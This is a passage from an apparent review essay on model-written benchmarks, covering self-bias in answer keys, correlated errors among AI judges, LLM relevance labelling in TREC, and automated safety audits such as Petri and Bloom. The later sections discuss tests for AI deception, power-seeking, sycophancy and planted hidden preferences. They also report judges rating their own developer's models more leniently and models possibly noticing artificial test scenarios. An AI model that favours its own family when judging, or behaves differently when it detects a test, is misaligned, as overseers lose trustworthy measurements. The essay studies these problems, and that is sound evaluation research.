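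The sets also differed in quality control. The team removed the hardest pairs and some that human reviewers had flagged from the first set, but nobody audited the second. This difference could change every judge's rating, but it would be odd for it to affect mainly the two judges that wrote the sets, and in the directions that self-bias predicts.

It is less obvious why a model would have an advantage on a test it wrote when the instructions supply the key. The reason may be that some of the flaws are matters of opinion, such as whether an answer is evasive or badly organised. Before publication, gpt-5.5's checks removed 379 of 1,200 pairs, many because it failed to identify the intended flaw or found a second one, so the flaws left are ones it had already recognised. Tang and colleagues reviewed 120 of the remaining pairs by hand and found 17 with an ambiguous or incorrect label. In such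 cases, a model that helped build the test will probably agree with the key more often than other models.

Which model wrote the test also affected what the paper concluded about opus-4.7. On conversations that gpt-5.5 wrote, opus-4.7 ranked below an older and smaller Claude model. This surprised Tang and colleagues, who tried four new prompts without closing the gap and concluded that opus-4.7 had reached the limit of its ability as a judge. Opus-4.7 ranked third on the test it wrote itself, but that doesn't prove it is a good judge either. A third set, written by a model unrelated to both, would give a fairer estimate.

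### Three studies that show no clear advantage

*DevBench* (Kumarappan, Golnari and colleagues, 2026) tests code completion, in which a model fills in a missing piece of a program. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3 each wrote 684 candidate items from identical prompts. After automatic checks and human review, 1,800 items remained, about 600 from each model. A program scores each answer by running the completed code against hidden tests.

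The team tested nine newer models, six of which came from the same developers as the generators. They used a regression to check whether a model passed more often on items from its own developer's generator, after controlling for the model, generator, programming language, type of task and length of the missing code. They describe the effect as small and not statistically significant. The nine models also ranked in much the same order on each generator's items, with a rank correlation of at least 0.91.

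*DevBench* may have found no significant same-developer effect only because it was too small to detect one. The nine models passed about 33% of the items on average. With 600 items per generator and six related models, the margin of error on the effect would be about 2 points at best. An advantage as large as the one Yuan and colleagues found in mathematics would be worth about 3.4 points here, so *DevBench* would probably have detected it. The advantage they found in language understanding would be worth about 1.9 points, which *DevBench* could easily have missed.

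Kumarappan and colleagues did not include the generators among the nine models they tested, so they measured whether models score higher on tests written by their predecessors, not whether models score higher on their own tests. They chose older generators to reduce circularity. A newer model may no longer make its predecessor's mistakes.

*From Static Benchmarks to Dynamic Protocol* (Yoa, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) describes ATAD, a test in which models look for faults in a text, such as a sentence that contradicts the rest or strays from the topic. A "teacher" agent writes each problem, an "orchestrator" agent checks that it is clear and fair, and a "student" agent tries to solve it. The teacher writes harder versions until the student fails one, which then enters the benchmark. The GPT, Claude, Gemini and LLaMA families each produced 700 problems this way.

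Yoa and colleagues average each model's overall accuracy across the four sets, so these results can't show whether a model did better on the set it wrote. A four-point gain on that set would raise the average by only one point. Comparing the sets separately would not settle the question either, because the benchmark mostly keeps problems that the student failed, and the student comes from the same family as the teacher. This filtering works against the model that wrote the set and could cancel out any advantage it had from writing the problems.

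The filter also removes the items that would most help the model that wrote them. If the teacher writes a wrong answer key and the student makes the same mistake, the procedure counts the problem as solved and replaces it with a harder one. Shared errors of this kind were the largest source of self-bias in Yuan and colleagues' experiments. If they were right about the cause, a model should gain less from writing ATAD problems than from writing a test without such a filter.

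**Conflicting duties.** Shin, Song and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4.1 to write the material for 13,914 stories in *RoleConflictBench*. In each story, a person's roles conflict, as when a parent has a sick child and a work deadline, and the model must say which role should come first. Each situation has one of three levels of urgency, and the benchmark measures how closely a model's choices follow these levels. The researchers reviewed the situations by hand. In a sample of 300 stories, the majority judgment of three human annotators matched the assigned levels 98% of the time.

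A model that always follows urgency would score 0, and random choices would score 50. All ten models did worse than random because they mostly preferred certain roles regardless of urgency. GPT-4.1 scored 73.3, slightly worse than Gemini 2.5 Flash at 72.1. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini came eighth with 80.4.

These scores show no sign that GPT-4.1 or its relative benefited from GPT-4.1 having written the stories, but they don't test this directly. GPT-4.1 might have come fourth on stories by another author. The large number of stories makes each model's score more precise, but doesn't show what that score would have been with a different author. People had checked Shin and colleagues' answer key, and the models failed because of their preferences, not because the stories were hard to understand, so having written the stories would give a model little help.

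### Why the results differ

The table compares the six studies on the points most likely to matter.

| Study | What the model wrote | What decided the right answer | Items | Did the author take its own test? | Advantage for the author |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yuan and colleagues | Questions and answers | The author's own key | 50 per subtopic for each author | Yes | Clear |
| Xu and colleagues | Texts to translate | The author's scores, or a separate program | 200 per language for each author | Yes | Clear, but smaller with the separate program |
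| Tang and colleagues | Conversations with a planted flaw | Instructions to the author | 652 and 107 | Yes | Clear |
| Kumarappan and colleagues | Code and hidden tests | Running the code | About 600 per author | No, only newer relatives | None detected |
| Yoa and colleagues | Texts with a fault | The author's key, after a filter | 700 per author | Yes | Not visible in the averaged results |
| Shin and colleagues | Situations for stories | Urgency levels that people checked | 13,914 | Yes | No sign |

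Sample size does not explain the pattern. The smallest set, the 107 pairs that opus-4.7 wrote, showed one of the largest effects. *DevBench* found no effect with about 600 items per author, though it could have missed a small advantage.

The source of the right answer explains more. Models gained most on tests they wrote when their own judgment determined what was correct, either through the answer key or through the scores they assigned. When Xu and colleagues replaced the test-writing model's scores with a separate program's, the advantage shrank for all three models. In *DevBench*, faulty code doesn't pass just because the model that wrote the test judges it correct.

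Yuan and colleagues' figures predict the *DevBench* result, so both studies can be right. Without the part due to wrong labels, their estimate of self-bias is about 0.045 in mathematics and 0.014 in language understanding. At *DevBench*'s average pass rate, those would amount to 1.5 points and half a point, both too small for *DevBench* to detect reliably.

*RankJudge* fits this explanation less well, because the models that wrote its test items had an advantage even though instructions fixed the answer key. If they had it because the flaws are partly matters of opinion, the advantage should be larger for vague flaws such as evasion than for clear ones such as refusal. The existing answers could show whether this is true, but 107 pairs across seven flaw types would leave only about 15 of each.

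Fluency may also affect self-bias. Models write common programming languages well, and Xu and colleagues found almost no writing advantage when the texts were in English. *DevBench* therefore has three features that should each reduce self-bias: models wrote it in languages they are fluent in, a computer can check the answers, and the models tested are newer than the ones that wrote it.

Researchers could remove the last of these inexpensively by running GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3 on *DevBench*'s existing items. If each model did better on the 600 items it wrote than its results on the other 1,200 would predict, then models have an advantage on items they wrote even when a computer checks the answers, and this advantage fades in later models. If none did, the answer key would become the most likely source of the advantage in the other studies.

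## What happens when a model writes the answer key?

A wrong answer key can raise or lower a model's score. If every question has exactly one correct answer, each response falls into one of five cases.

| Answer key | Model's answer | Adds to true accuracy | Adds to measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Yes | Yes |
| Right | Wrong | No | No |
| Wrong | Same as the key | No | Yes |
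| Wrong | Right | Yes | No |
| Wrong | Wrong in a different way | No | No |

True and measured accuracy differ only when the key is wrong and the model either repeats its error or gives the correct answer. It follows that

measured accuracy − true accuracy = share of items where the model repeats the key's error − share of items where the model is right and the key is wrong

Suppose an answer key is wrong on 100 of 1,000 items. Models S and T each answer 870 of the 900 correctly keyed items correctly and differ only on the other 100.

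| | S | T |
|---|---|---|
| Correct on sound items | 870 | 870 |
| Repeats the key's error | 70 | 10 |
| Correct where the key is wrong | 10 | 70 |
| Makes a different error where the key is wrong | 20 | 20 |
| True score | 88% | 94% |
| Measured score | 94% | 88% |

T is better by six points, but the test puts S ahead by six. S even beats a perfect solver, which would score 90%.

The key's error rate limits the bias but does not determine it. A model that repeated the key's error on 40 of the 100 wrongly keyed items and was right on another 40 would get exactly its true score. At most, a key that is wrong on 10% of items can move one model's score by 10 points in either direction and change the gap between two models by 20 points. If one model is truly ahead by more than twice the key's error rate, the key cannot reverse their order.

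Answer keys written by models can contain enough errors to matter. Yuan and colleagues had seven models write mathematics answer keys, then used o3-mini to check them. It marked 7% of QwQ-32B's answers wrong and 18% of Qwen-Plus's.

### Does a model always do better on its own key?

A model scores 100% against a key it wrote only if it repeats every answer, and models don't always answer the same way twice. Yuan and colleagues give a proof that allows for this variation. They describe each model by its probability of giving each possible answer to a question, and treat writing the key and taking the test as two independent draws from those probabilities.

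Let pᵢ(y) be the probability that model i gives answer y, and let n be the number of models. The proof compares two averages:

E₁ (own keys) = average over all models i of Σ pᵢ(y)²

E₂ (all keys) = average over all pairs i, j of Σ pᵢ(y) pⱼ(y)

Each sum runs over the possible answers. Since (pᵢ − pⱼ)² = pᵢ² + pⱼ² − 2pᵢpⱼ, adding up these squares over all n² pairs gives 2n² (E₁ − E₂). Therefore

E₁ − E₂ = (1 ÷ 2n²) × sum over all i, j and y of (pᵢ(y) − pⱼ(y))²

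A sum of squares can't be negative, so E₁ is at least as large as E₂. On average, models agree with their own keys at least as often as with keys in general. The two averages are equal only if all the models have identical probabilities.

Yuan and colleagues describe E₂ as the case where another model writes the key, but their average also includes each model paired with itself. Leaving those pairs out multiplies the gap by n ÷ (n − 1), so the inequality still holds.

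The proof establishes nothing about any single model. Suppose a question has two options, A and B. Model G chooses A 60% of the time and B 40%, while model H always chooses A.

| Who writes the key | G's expected score | H's expected score |
|---|---|---|
| G | 52% | 60% |
| H | 60% | 100% |

The models average 76% on their own keys and 60% on each other's, as the proof requires. But G scores lower on its own key than on H's, and H scores higher than G on G's key. A model that often contradicts itself can lose points by writing the key.

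The proof also doesn't show that a model's own key overstates its accuracy, although it is titled "Self-Labeling Inflates Expected Accuracy" in the appendix. The calculation never uses the correct answer. G's own key puts its accuracy on this question at 52%, which is too low if A is correct, because G's true accuracy is then 60%, and too high if B is correct, because it is then 40%. With two options, a model's own key overstates its accuracy on a question only if the model gets that question wrong more often than right.

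The inflation must therefore come from questions that a model consistently gets wrong. Yuan and colleagues found that wrong labels were the largest part of self-bias, which suggests that there are enough such questions to cause the inflation.

### How often do models make the same mistake?

An error in the answer key helps another model only if that model makes the same error. Kim and colleagues found that when two models both answer a question wrong, they choose the same wrong option far more often than chance predicts. Agreement was 2 to 7 percentage points higher for pairs from the same developer, depending on the leaderboard, and about 8 points higher for pairs with the same base architecture.

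Some pairs of models make similar errors for no known reason. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X v3 were both wrong on about 22% of the questions, and on those they gave the same wrong answer 99.87% of the time. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between the two.

They then used one model's answers as the answer key and scored the other models against it. With every key, models weaker than the key-writer scored above their true accuracy and stronger ones scored below it. The identity explains both results. A weaker model loses few points for being right where the key is wrong, and it gains many by repeating the key's errors. A stronger model must be right on some items where the key is wrong, and it loses a point on each. Models from the key-writer's company often gained the most.

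In Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, the measure of similarity is agreement beyond what two models' accuracies would produce by chance:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two models each answer 80% of four-option questions correctly. If their errors were independent, both would be right on 64% of questions and both would choose the same wrong option on 1.3%, so they would agree on 65.3% by chance. If they actually agree on 80% of questions, their similarity is (80 − 65.3) ÷ (100 − 65.3), or 0.42. The score would be 0 for independent models and 1 for models that always agree. The full measure uses the probability each model assigns to every option.

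Goel and colleagues tested whether judges favour models that resemble them. They gave 39 models 8,707 MMLU-Pro questions, once with options and once without. Nine judges marked the free-form answers as right or wrong without seeing the answer key, so each judge in effect used its own. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of answers from the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B as correct, and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. On the multiple-choice version, scored with the published key, Llama-3.1-70B got 51% and Qwen2.5-7B got 41%.

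All nine judges gave higher marks to models that were more similar to them. After the team controlled for accuracy, the correlations between similarity and marks were still between 0.35 and 0.65. This doesn't prove that similarity caused the higher marks, because the team couldn't make a model less similar to a judge without also changing its ability.

They also compared 130 models from a public leaderboard with others of about the same accuracy from different developers. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. Harder questions explained little of this, and the trend was stronger among models trained to follow instructions.

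Newer models show the same pattern. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had models choose the better of two responses and compared their choices with the labels in RewardBench, a test for judges. They converted the correlation between the judges' errors into an effective number of independent judges:

effective number = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × average error correlation)

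Ten judges, made from five small open models with two prompts each, had an average correlation of 0.21, which makes them equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. The next table compares four groups on the same 400 pairs of responses.

| Judges | Number | Average accuracy | Error correlation | Effective number | Accuracy of majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small open models | 5 | 66% | 0.20 | 2.8 | 70.5% |
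| Gemini models | 3 | 87% | 0.42 | 1.6 | 88.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 3 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
| Five small open models and six leading ones | 11 | 78% | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |

GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 come from different companies, but their errors coincided 7.7 times as often as independent errors would. The effective number measures how much separate evidence a group provides, not how accurate it is. The mixed group provides the most, but the majority vote of the three leading models is more accurate.

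Some of the high correlation may come from wrong labels in RewardBench. Where a label is wrong, every judge that picks the better response appears to make the same error. Suppose 4% of the labels are wrong and each judge has an independent 4% chance of a real error. The judges would appear to be about 92% accurate, with an error correlation of about 0.46, even though their real errors were unrelated. Hossain and colleagues found that adding wrong labels barely changed the correlation among the ten judges made from small models. Those judges make so many real errors that a few wrong labels have little effect. The leading models make fewer, so the result may not hold for them.

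On a second dataset, about safety, the same three leading models had a correlation of 0.60 and an accuracy of only 71%. A few wrong labels can't explain that many shared errors, although the models and the human labellers may have had different standards.

Correlations between pairs of models also understate how often a whole group fails. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) tested 67 models from 21 developers on 330 problems from MATH-500, a mathematics benchmark. All 67 models failed on 17 of the problems, or 5.2%. A statistical model fitted to the correlations between pairs predicted that they would all fail on 2.3%. Because the count is small, the true rate could be anywhere from 3% to 8%. Some of the 17 problems may also have wrong published answers.

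Models that miss the same question don't always choose the same wrong answer. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds*, an earlier analysis of MMLU-Pro, found 160 questions, out of more than 12,000, that all 37 models missed. All 37 chose the same wrong option on only one of them.

### Why is agreement between models weak evidence?

A benchmark builder might have several other models answer each question and keep only those where every model's answer matches the generator's key. This works well if the models' errors are independent.

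Suppose a model writes an answer key for 1,000 items and gets 100 wrong. Three other models then check the key, and each agrees with a correct answer 90% of the time and with a wrong one 10% of the time. If they err independently, all three will confirm about 656 of the 900 correct answers and, on average, 0.1 of the 100 wrong ones, so a test made up of only the confirmed items would have almost no errors in its key.

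Now suppose that all three models make the same mistake on 40 of the 100 wrong keys. The checkers confirm those keys too, so about 6% of the keys in the resulting test are wrong. That is lower than the original 10%, but roughly 400 times the rate calculated for independent errors.

The remaining errors are also the most harmful kind. A tested model that makes the same mistakes as the checkers gains about 6 points, and one that gives all 40 correct answers loses about 6. The builder has cut the error rate nearly in half, but the remaining errors can still shift the gap between those two models by 12 points.

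Taking a majority vote instead doesn't solve the problem. *SLMJury* (2026) tested all ten possible three-judge panels drawn from its five best small models, and the best panel was right 89.61% of the time, compared with 89.55% for the best single judge. On the Colombian law questions, a vote of 15 models did worse than the best one alone. No method of choosing among models' answers can help with questions that every model gets wrong. A key assembled from the answers of the 67 models in Chen's experiment could be right on at most 94.8% of the problems, even if the builder chose a correct answer whenever any model gave one.

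Agreement among models is more informative when it contradicts a key written by people. For instance, when nearly all 37 models gave the same answer and it differed from the MMLU-Pro key, the item was usually faulty. People and models probably make different mistakes, so comparing their answers can reveal some of both. When a model wrote the key, other models may agree with it only because they learned from similar data.

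### Can models label search results?

Researchers who evaluate search engines have argued about model-written answer keys more directly than anyone else. Their tests consist of documents, search requests and an answer key of *relevance labels*, which record how well each document answers each request. A search engine scores well if it ranks the documents labelled relevant near the top.

The best-known tests come from TREC, the Text Retrieval Conference, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has run since 1991. For a typical TREC task, about six contractors spend two to four weeks labeling the documents. A model could do this much faster and for much less money.

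*UMBRELA* (Upadhyay, Pradeep and Thakur, 2024) introduced a free tool for the purpose, based on a method Microsoft developed for Bing. TREC then used it alongside human assessors in a 2024 evaluation. *A Large-Scale Study of Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models* (Upadhyay, 2024) found that the rankings from the two kinds of labels correlated highly across 77 sets of search results from 19 teams. It concluded that UMBRELA's labels "can replace fully manual judgments" for comparing systems. Having people refine the model's labels did not appear to bring the rankings closer to the fully human ones.

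The defenders' argument can hold even if some labels are wrong. People often disagree about relevance, and a 1998 study by Ellen Voorhees found that swapping one person's labels for another's hardly changed the ranking of TREC systems. The identity shows how the same can happen with accuracy scores, since errors in the key don't change the ranking if they shift every system's score by about the same amount.

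Soboroff (2024) argues in *Don't Use LLMs to Make Relevance Judgments* that whoever writes the answer key sets the highest performance the test can measure. A system that reproduces the labels exactly gets a perfect score. If another system finds a relevant document that the labels miss, the test counts it as an error. Soboroff proves that no ranking can score higher than one that puts all the documents labelled relevant first.

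He acknowledges that human labels impose the same limit, but considers human judgment a reasonable target because search systems exist to serve people. If a model were better than people at judging relevance, he argues, developers should use it as the search system. Testing that system against its own labels would then make no sense.

In an experiment published in 2001, Soboroff and two colleagues replaced the human labels with a random selection from the documents that the competing systems had found, and the best systems then looked like the worst. Later work found that in one TREC evaluation, an average of 11 systems had found each relevant document, compared with 3 for each irrelevant one. Random selection therefore mostly rewarded systems for finding what the others found, and the best systems lost points for also finding relevant documents that the others had missed.

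The proof is sound, but Soboroff concludes too much from it when he says that a newer, better model will necessarily score below the old one. The better model will score below the model that wrote the labels, which gets 100%, but it can still score above every other model if the labels are mostly right. In the example at the start of this section, T scored below S because S repeated so many of the key's errors. T would still have scored above any model with a true score below 74%.

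The ceiling should therefore matter most for systems that are close in quality, especially the best ones.

**The top of the ranking.** *LLM-based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment* (Clarke and Dietz, 2024) found roughly this in the same TREC results. It used Kendall's tau, the share of system pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders.

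| Systems compared | Kendall's tau | Pairs in opposite orders |
|---|---|---|
| All 75 | 0.89 | About 6% |
| Best 60 by human labels | 0.85 | 8% |
| Best 20 by human labels | 0.51 | 24% |
| Best 15 by human labels | 0.56 | 21% |

The high overall figure depends partly on weak systems that any reasonable labels would rank near the bottom. Researchers usually want to know whether a new system beats the best existing ones, and UMBRELA's labels and human labels disagreed on about a quarter of those comparisons. The system that ranked first with UMBRELA's labels ranked fifth with human ones.

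Noise could explain some of this. People had labelled only 27 of the 301 search requests, and systems with similar scores will swap places in any two noisy rankings. Researchers would need a second group of people to label the same requests to find out how much of the disagreement comes from the model. If the two human rankings also had a tau of about 0.5 among the best 20 systems, the low tau would not be evidence against UMBRELA. Clarke and Dietz do not report such a comparison.

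Noise is less likely to explain the change in rank of one entry, which a team at Clarke's university designed to exploit automatic labels. The team collected the top 20 documents from each of 15 preliminary searches, had GPT-4o grade and rank them, and submitted them in that order. The entry came fifth with UMBRELA's labels and 28th with human labels.

**Circularity.** The same problem can arise without cheating. *Perspectives on Large Language Models for Relevance Judgment* (2023) had already warned about models evaluating systems built on similar models. It suggested, as a possible defence, that the labelling model might be too expensive to use in a search engine. But the paper noted that this defence fails if the model only has to reorder a few documents that a cheaper system has already found.

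Clarke and Dietz simulated what would happen if every team used UMBRELA's labels to reorder its systems' results. They then scored the reordered results with both UMBRELA's labels and human ones. Twelve systems scored above 0.95 out of 1 with UMBRELA's labels, but only between 0.68 and 0.72 with human labels. Kendall's tau between the two rankings fell to 0.63 among the best 60 systems and 0.44 among the best 20. Among the best five it was −0.40, so the rankings disagreed on the order of seven of the ten pairs.

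This is an extreme case, because the systems had the exact labels that the test then used, which real developers could only approximate. The simulation also partly supports the defenders, since reordering by UMBRELA's labels consistently improved the results as judged by people. Developers therefore have an honest reason to build the same model into their systems, but the more of them do so, the less the labels can distinguish between those systems.

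*Re-Rankers as Relevance Judges* (2026) supports the concern about favouritism. It had models built for reordering search results write the labels, and each model rated its own results highest, then those of models from the same family, then the rest.

How much the labels' errors matter also depends on the measure used to score systems. *NormasTCU* (2026), a study of search in Brazilian Portuguese, found that models tended to label too many documents as relevant. Their labels still seemed suitable for comparing systems on two measures that depend on how high relevant documents rank. The labels were inadequate for measuring the share of the top ten results that are relevant and the share of all relevant documents that reach the top ten. Both measures ignore order within the top ten, so a wrongly labelled document in tenth place counts as much as one in first.

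Soboroff allows one exception to his rule. A model can write useful labels if it has information that the tested systems lack, for example because its developers trained it on human labels for the same search requests. Its labels may then draw on people's actual judgments of which documents were relevant, while the tested systems have to predict those judgments. The advantage lasts only until developers train their systems on the same information.

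## Can models write tests of their own safety and values?

Tests of safety and values mostly measure behaviour such as sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), deception and political slant. A grader can't look up whether a reply is too flattering, as they could look up the capital of Australia. In one scenario in Anthropic's *Petri* (2025), a tool that uses models to test other models, a user believes their doctor is poisoning them through a hospital drip. A reply that takes the fear seriously might be good care or might reinforce a delusion, and two sensible people could mark it differently.

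A generator has more influence over a test of safety or values than over a mathematics test. Someone can find the mistake in a wrong sum, whereas an odd definition of sycophancy in the generated questions becomes part of what the test measures. An audit sample can show whether people agree with the labels, but there may be no independent fact to settle a disagreement.

The choice of scenarios affects the result even if every verdict is right. Suppose a model flatters users in 60% of conversations about their feelings and 10% of conversations about their code. If a generator sets 80% of its scenarios in conversations about feelings and the rest in conversations about code, the measured flattery rate will be 50%. If it sets only 20% in conversations about feelings, the rate will be 20%. Neither figure is wrong, because nobody has defined a standard mix of conversations.

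### The first model-written tests of behaviour

The practice goes back to *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations*, which Perez and colleagues published in 2022. Their data include Anthropic's Advanced AI Risk dataset, which has about 24,500 multiple-choice questions in 16 categories, such as the desire for power, wealth or survival. People wrote roughly a third of the questions and language models wrote the rest.

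*Improving Model-Written Evals for AI Safety Benchmarking*, a project from the summer of 2024, describes the method and checks the results. Researchers gave an early internal version of Claude a description of a behaviour and some example questions. It wrote one question at a time, each with two possible answers. In a separate step, a model decided which answer showed the behaviour. Crowd workers then spot-checked the items. A tested model replies with a single letter, and its score is the share of replies that match the behaviour.

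The 2024 team compared human-written questions with model-written ones. If both sets measured the same thing, a model should score about the same on each. GPT-3.5's scores differed by 14 percentage points on average and Claude 3 Haiku's by 23. The largest gap was for power-seeking, where Haiku chose the power-seeking answer on 25% of the human-written questions and 88% of the model-written ones.

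That last comparison may be misleading. The team also found that the answer keys for power-seeking and wealth-seeking were entirely inverted. If the power-seeking key was still inverted when they compared the scores, Haiku really chose the power-seeking answer on 12% of the model-written questions, and the gap is 13 points instead of 63. Inverted keys can't explain every gap, though, because the scores also differed by more than 40 points on a model's willingness to coordinate with other versions of itself, and the team did not report that key as inverted.

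There were many smaller faults. Some items had no question, and some questions appeared more than ten times. A few answers contained hints, such as "(CORRECT)" or "(PICK THIS)". A model may get a high score for a dangerous trait just because it followed such a hint.

The team then wrote new questions with a newer model, and the gap between human-written and model-written questions shrank to 2 or 3 points. But this worked only after they extracted the main topics of the human-written questions and told the model to use them. Much of the original gap may therefore have come from differences in topic, as in the flattery example.

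The human-written questions are not a perfect standard either. When GPT-4o mini graded the questions from 1 to 10, those written by models averaged 8.1 and those written by people 7.2. The team chose a grader from another developer because of evidence that models favour their own text. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) found that models preferred their own news summaries by more than human ratings could justify. The three models it tested also tended to give human summaries lower marks than model-written ones, so a grader from another developer may still prefer machine-written questions.

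### From fixed questions to simulated conversations

A multiple-choice question about power records only what a model says it would do. Newer tools simulate a situation and record how the model acts in it. To use Petri, a person writes a *seed*, which is a short description of a situation and of what to look for. The rest is automatic:

1. An *auditor* model writes the tested model's background instructions, plays the user, and makes up the results of any tools the tested model uses, such as a web search.
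2. The auditor adapts to the tested model's replies. It can also rewind the conversation and try a different approach.
3. A judge scores the transcript from 1 to 10 on 36 dimensions, such as deceiving the user.

Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*, the documentation for the current version, includes an example seed about sycophancy towards a user in a manic episode. The seed is one paragraph long, so the auditor invents nearly everything the tested model reads.

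Bloom, a second Anthropic tool (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025), leaves even more to models. The user describes a behaviour and can add example transcripts. A model then works out what the behaviour involves, invents the scenarios and runs the conversations, and a judge scores how strongly the behaviour appears. The main result is the *elicitation rate*, the share of conversations that score at least 7 out of 10. Bloom is meant for measuring how common a known behaviour is, whereas Petri is meant for discovering unexpected behaviour.

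The table shows which models did the work for the results that Anthropic published with each release.

| Release | Source of the scenarios | Auditor | Judge | Comparison with human scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Petri, October 2025 | 111 seeds | Two Claude models (Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4), two OpenAI models (GPT-5 and o4-mini) and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro | The same five models | None published |
| Bloom, December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.1 | Claude Opus 4.1 | Claude Opus 4.1 | 40 transcripts |
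| Petri 2.0, January 2026 | 181 seeds | Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1 | Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1 | None published |

Users can assign other models to these roles, including close relatives of the tested model. In an example in Petri's documentation (*Core Concepts*), one Claude model audits another. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) used GPT-5.5 as both auditor and judge to test versions of GPT-4.1 trained on different data. If GPT-5.5 is lenient towards OpenAI's models, it should be about equally lenient towards all these versions, so the bias should have little effect on the study's comparisons between them. The same setup would be a poor way to compare GPT-4.1 with Claude.

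### The case for automated tests

The builders' best argument is speed. Gupta and colleagues ran tests of four behaviours on 16 models, and say each test took only a few days to plan, refine and generate. The hand-built alternatives they list are small. One well-known sabotage test has 17 environments, and a test of whether models favour their own developer's products has 110 prompts. Anthropic reports using Petri to rebuild an experiment in about 15 minutes, after building it by hand had taken more than an afternoon.

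Speed also makes it practical to replace a test that has leaked or become too easy, because both tools can generate new conversations from the same starting description. Petri's library gained 70 seeds in its first three and a half months.

The third argument is coverage. For the first Petri release, 14 models each went through 555 conversations, and five judges scored every one, producing nearly 39,000 sets of scores. No team of people could read that many long transcripts. Anthropic is also fairly modest about the results, saying that Petri is not primarily a benchmark, that it doesn't replace careful human review, and that its scores are mainly useful for comparing models, not as absolute rates.

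However, favouritism would do harm when these tests are used to compare models. The tests can fail in three ways. The test may leave out a behaviour, the judge may share a mistaken view with the model it judges, or the tested model may notice that the scenario is artificial. Researchers have measured artificiality directly and have tested judges for favouritism several times. They have much less evidence on missing behaviours because they cannot count scenarios that nobody thought of.

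### Do judges favour their own developer's models?

The first Petri report found what Anthropic calls "slight evidence" that some judges score their own developer's models more favourably. As a judge, GPT-5 gave OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and o4-mini lower scores for misaligned behaviour than the other judges did, but its scores for other developers' models were closer to theirs. Anthropic did not report the same pattern for its own judges, although the two Claude judges agreed with each other more than any other pair did.

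Averaging over several judges reduces this bias but doesn't remove it. Two of Petri's five original judges came from Anthropic, two from OpenAI and one from Google. If each judge took one point off the misalignment scores of its own developer's models, the average score would fall by 0.4 points for Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, by 0.2 for Google's, and not at all for other developers' models.

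Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 roughly tied for the best overall record, while Grok-4 and Kimi K2, whose developers had no model among the judges, scored poorly for deceiving users. But being a judge did not guarantee a good score, since Gemini 2.5 Pro was one of the judges and did worst on unprompted deception.

Later studies found little favouritism. *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026) had Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro score about 450 transcripts on a five-point scale. The Claude judge rated Claude models 0.34 points higher than other models, but the GPT and Gemini judges also rated them higher, by 0.39 and 0.35 points. After adjusting for how each judge used the scale, the paper puts the remaining bias at 0.01 points. *Corporate Loyalty* (2026), a study of whether models play down controversies about their creators, tested whether its judges were partial to their own companies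 and found no significant partiality for any of seven developers.

These results are evidence against judges favouring their own family, but not against mistakes that all the judges share. If all three judges in *Pressure Reveals Character* liked some feature of Claude's style that has nothing to do with safety, they would all rate Claude higher and the measured bias would still be close to zero. Hossain and colleagues found that models from different developers make many of the same errors on a safety dataset. Only a comparison with people can reveal shared errors, and *Pressure Reveals Character* reports that human checks supported its judges.

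For Bloom, Gupta and colleagues scored 40 transcripts by hand and compared their scores with those of 11 models. Claude Opus 4.1 came closest, with a rank correlation of 0.86, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.5 with 0.75. Opus 4.1 agreed with the human scores best at the top and bottom of the scale, where agreement matters most for a test that counts scores of 7 or more. When Opus 4.1 and the humans disagreed sharply, the team saw no consistent pattern in the model's errors.

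This evidence is useful but limited. With 40 transcripts, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.7 to 0.9. The transcripts cover 12 behaviours, with three or four transcripts per behaviour, so a judge could be poor at one behaviour without it being visible in the average. The people who built the tool also provided the human scores. They refined the judge's instructions by looking at the Claude models' mistakes, and they acknowledge that this is probably part of why those models did best.

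Bloom's published results are more open to favouritism than Petri's, because one Claude model, Opus 4.1, wrote the scenarios, ran the conversations and judged them. One of the four tests measured whether models favour themselves when they are supposed to be neutral, so Opus 4.1 had to know which model it was judging. On a similar test, Sonnet 4.5 was the least biased of four Claude models, and the ranking matched one that Anthropic had already published. Sonnet 4.5 stayed least biased in nearly all the settings the team tried, but the order of the other three changed when the team varied how much Opus 4.1 reasoned. Repeating the test with a judge from another developer would be a better check for favouritism than repeating it with different settings.

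A developer can also gain an advantage even if the judge is unbiased. Anthropic has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5. If it fixes the problems Petri finds, its models will improve on Petri's seeds, perhaps more than on behaviour the seeds don't cover. Later in 2026, Anthropic handed Petri to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit, so that people would see its results as neutral. The handover gives an outside body control over future versions, but users still have to choose an auditor and a judge.

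### Which behaviours does the test leave out?

Petri's coverage depends on its seeds, and Anthropic says that current models are poor at inventing realistic scenarios from scratch. They are better at producing variations on a person's idea. More variations make the estimate for one behaviour more precise without extending the test to other behaviours.

*Distill to Detect* (2026) shows how a test can miss a behaviour, in this case a hidden preference that someone has planted in a model. The paper explains that Petri's standard setup underreports these preferences because the seeds don't prompt the auditor to look for unusual preferences and the judge has no dimension for scoring them. The researchers kept Petri's framework but wrote five new seeds and replaced the scoring. They also replaced the instructions that encourage long conversations, which tend to obscure a preference that shows in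 a single word.

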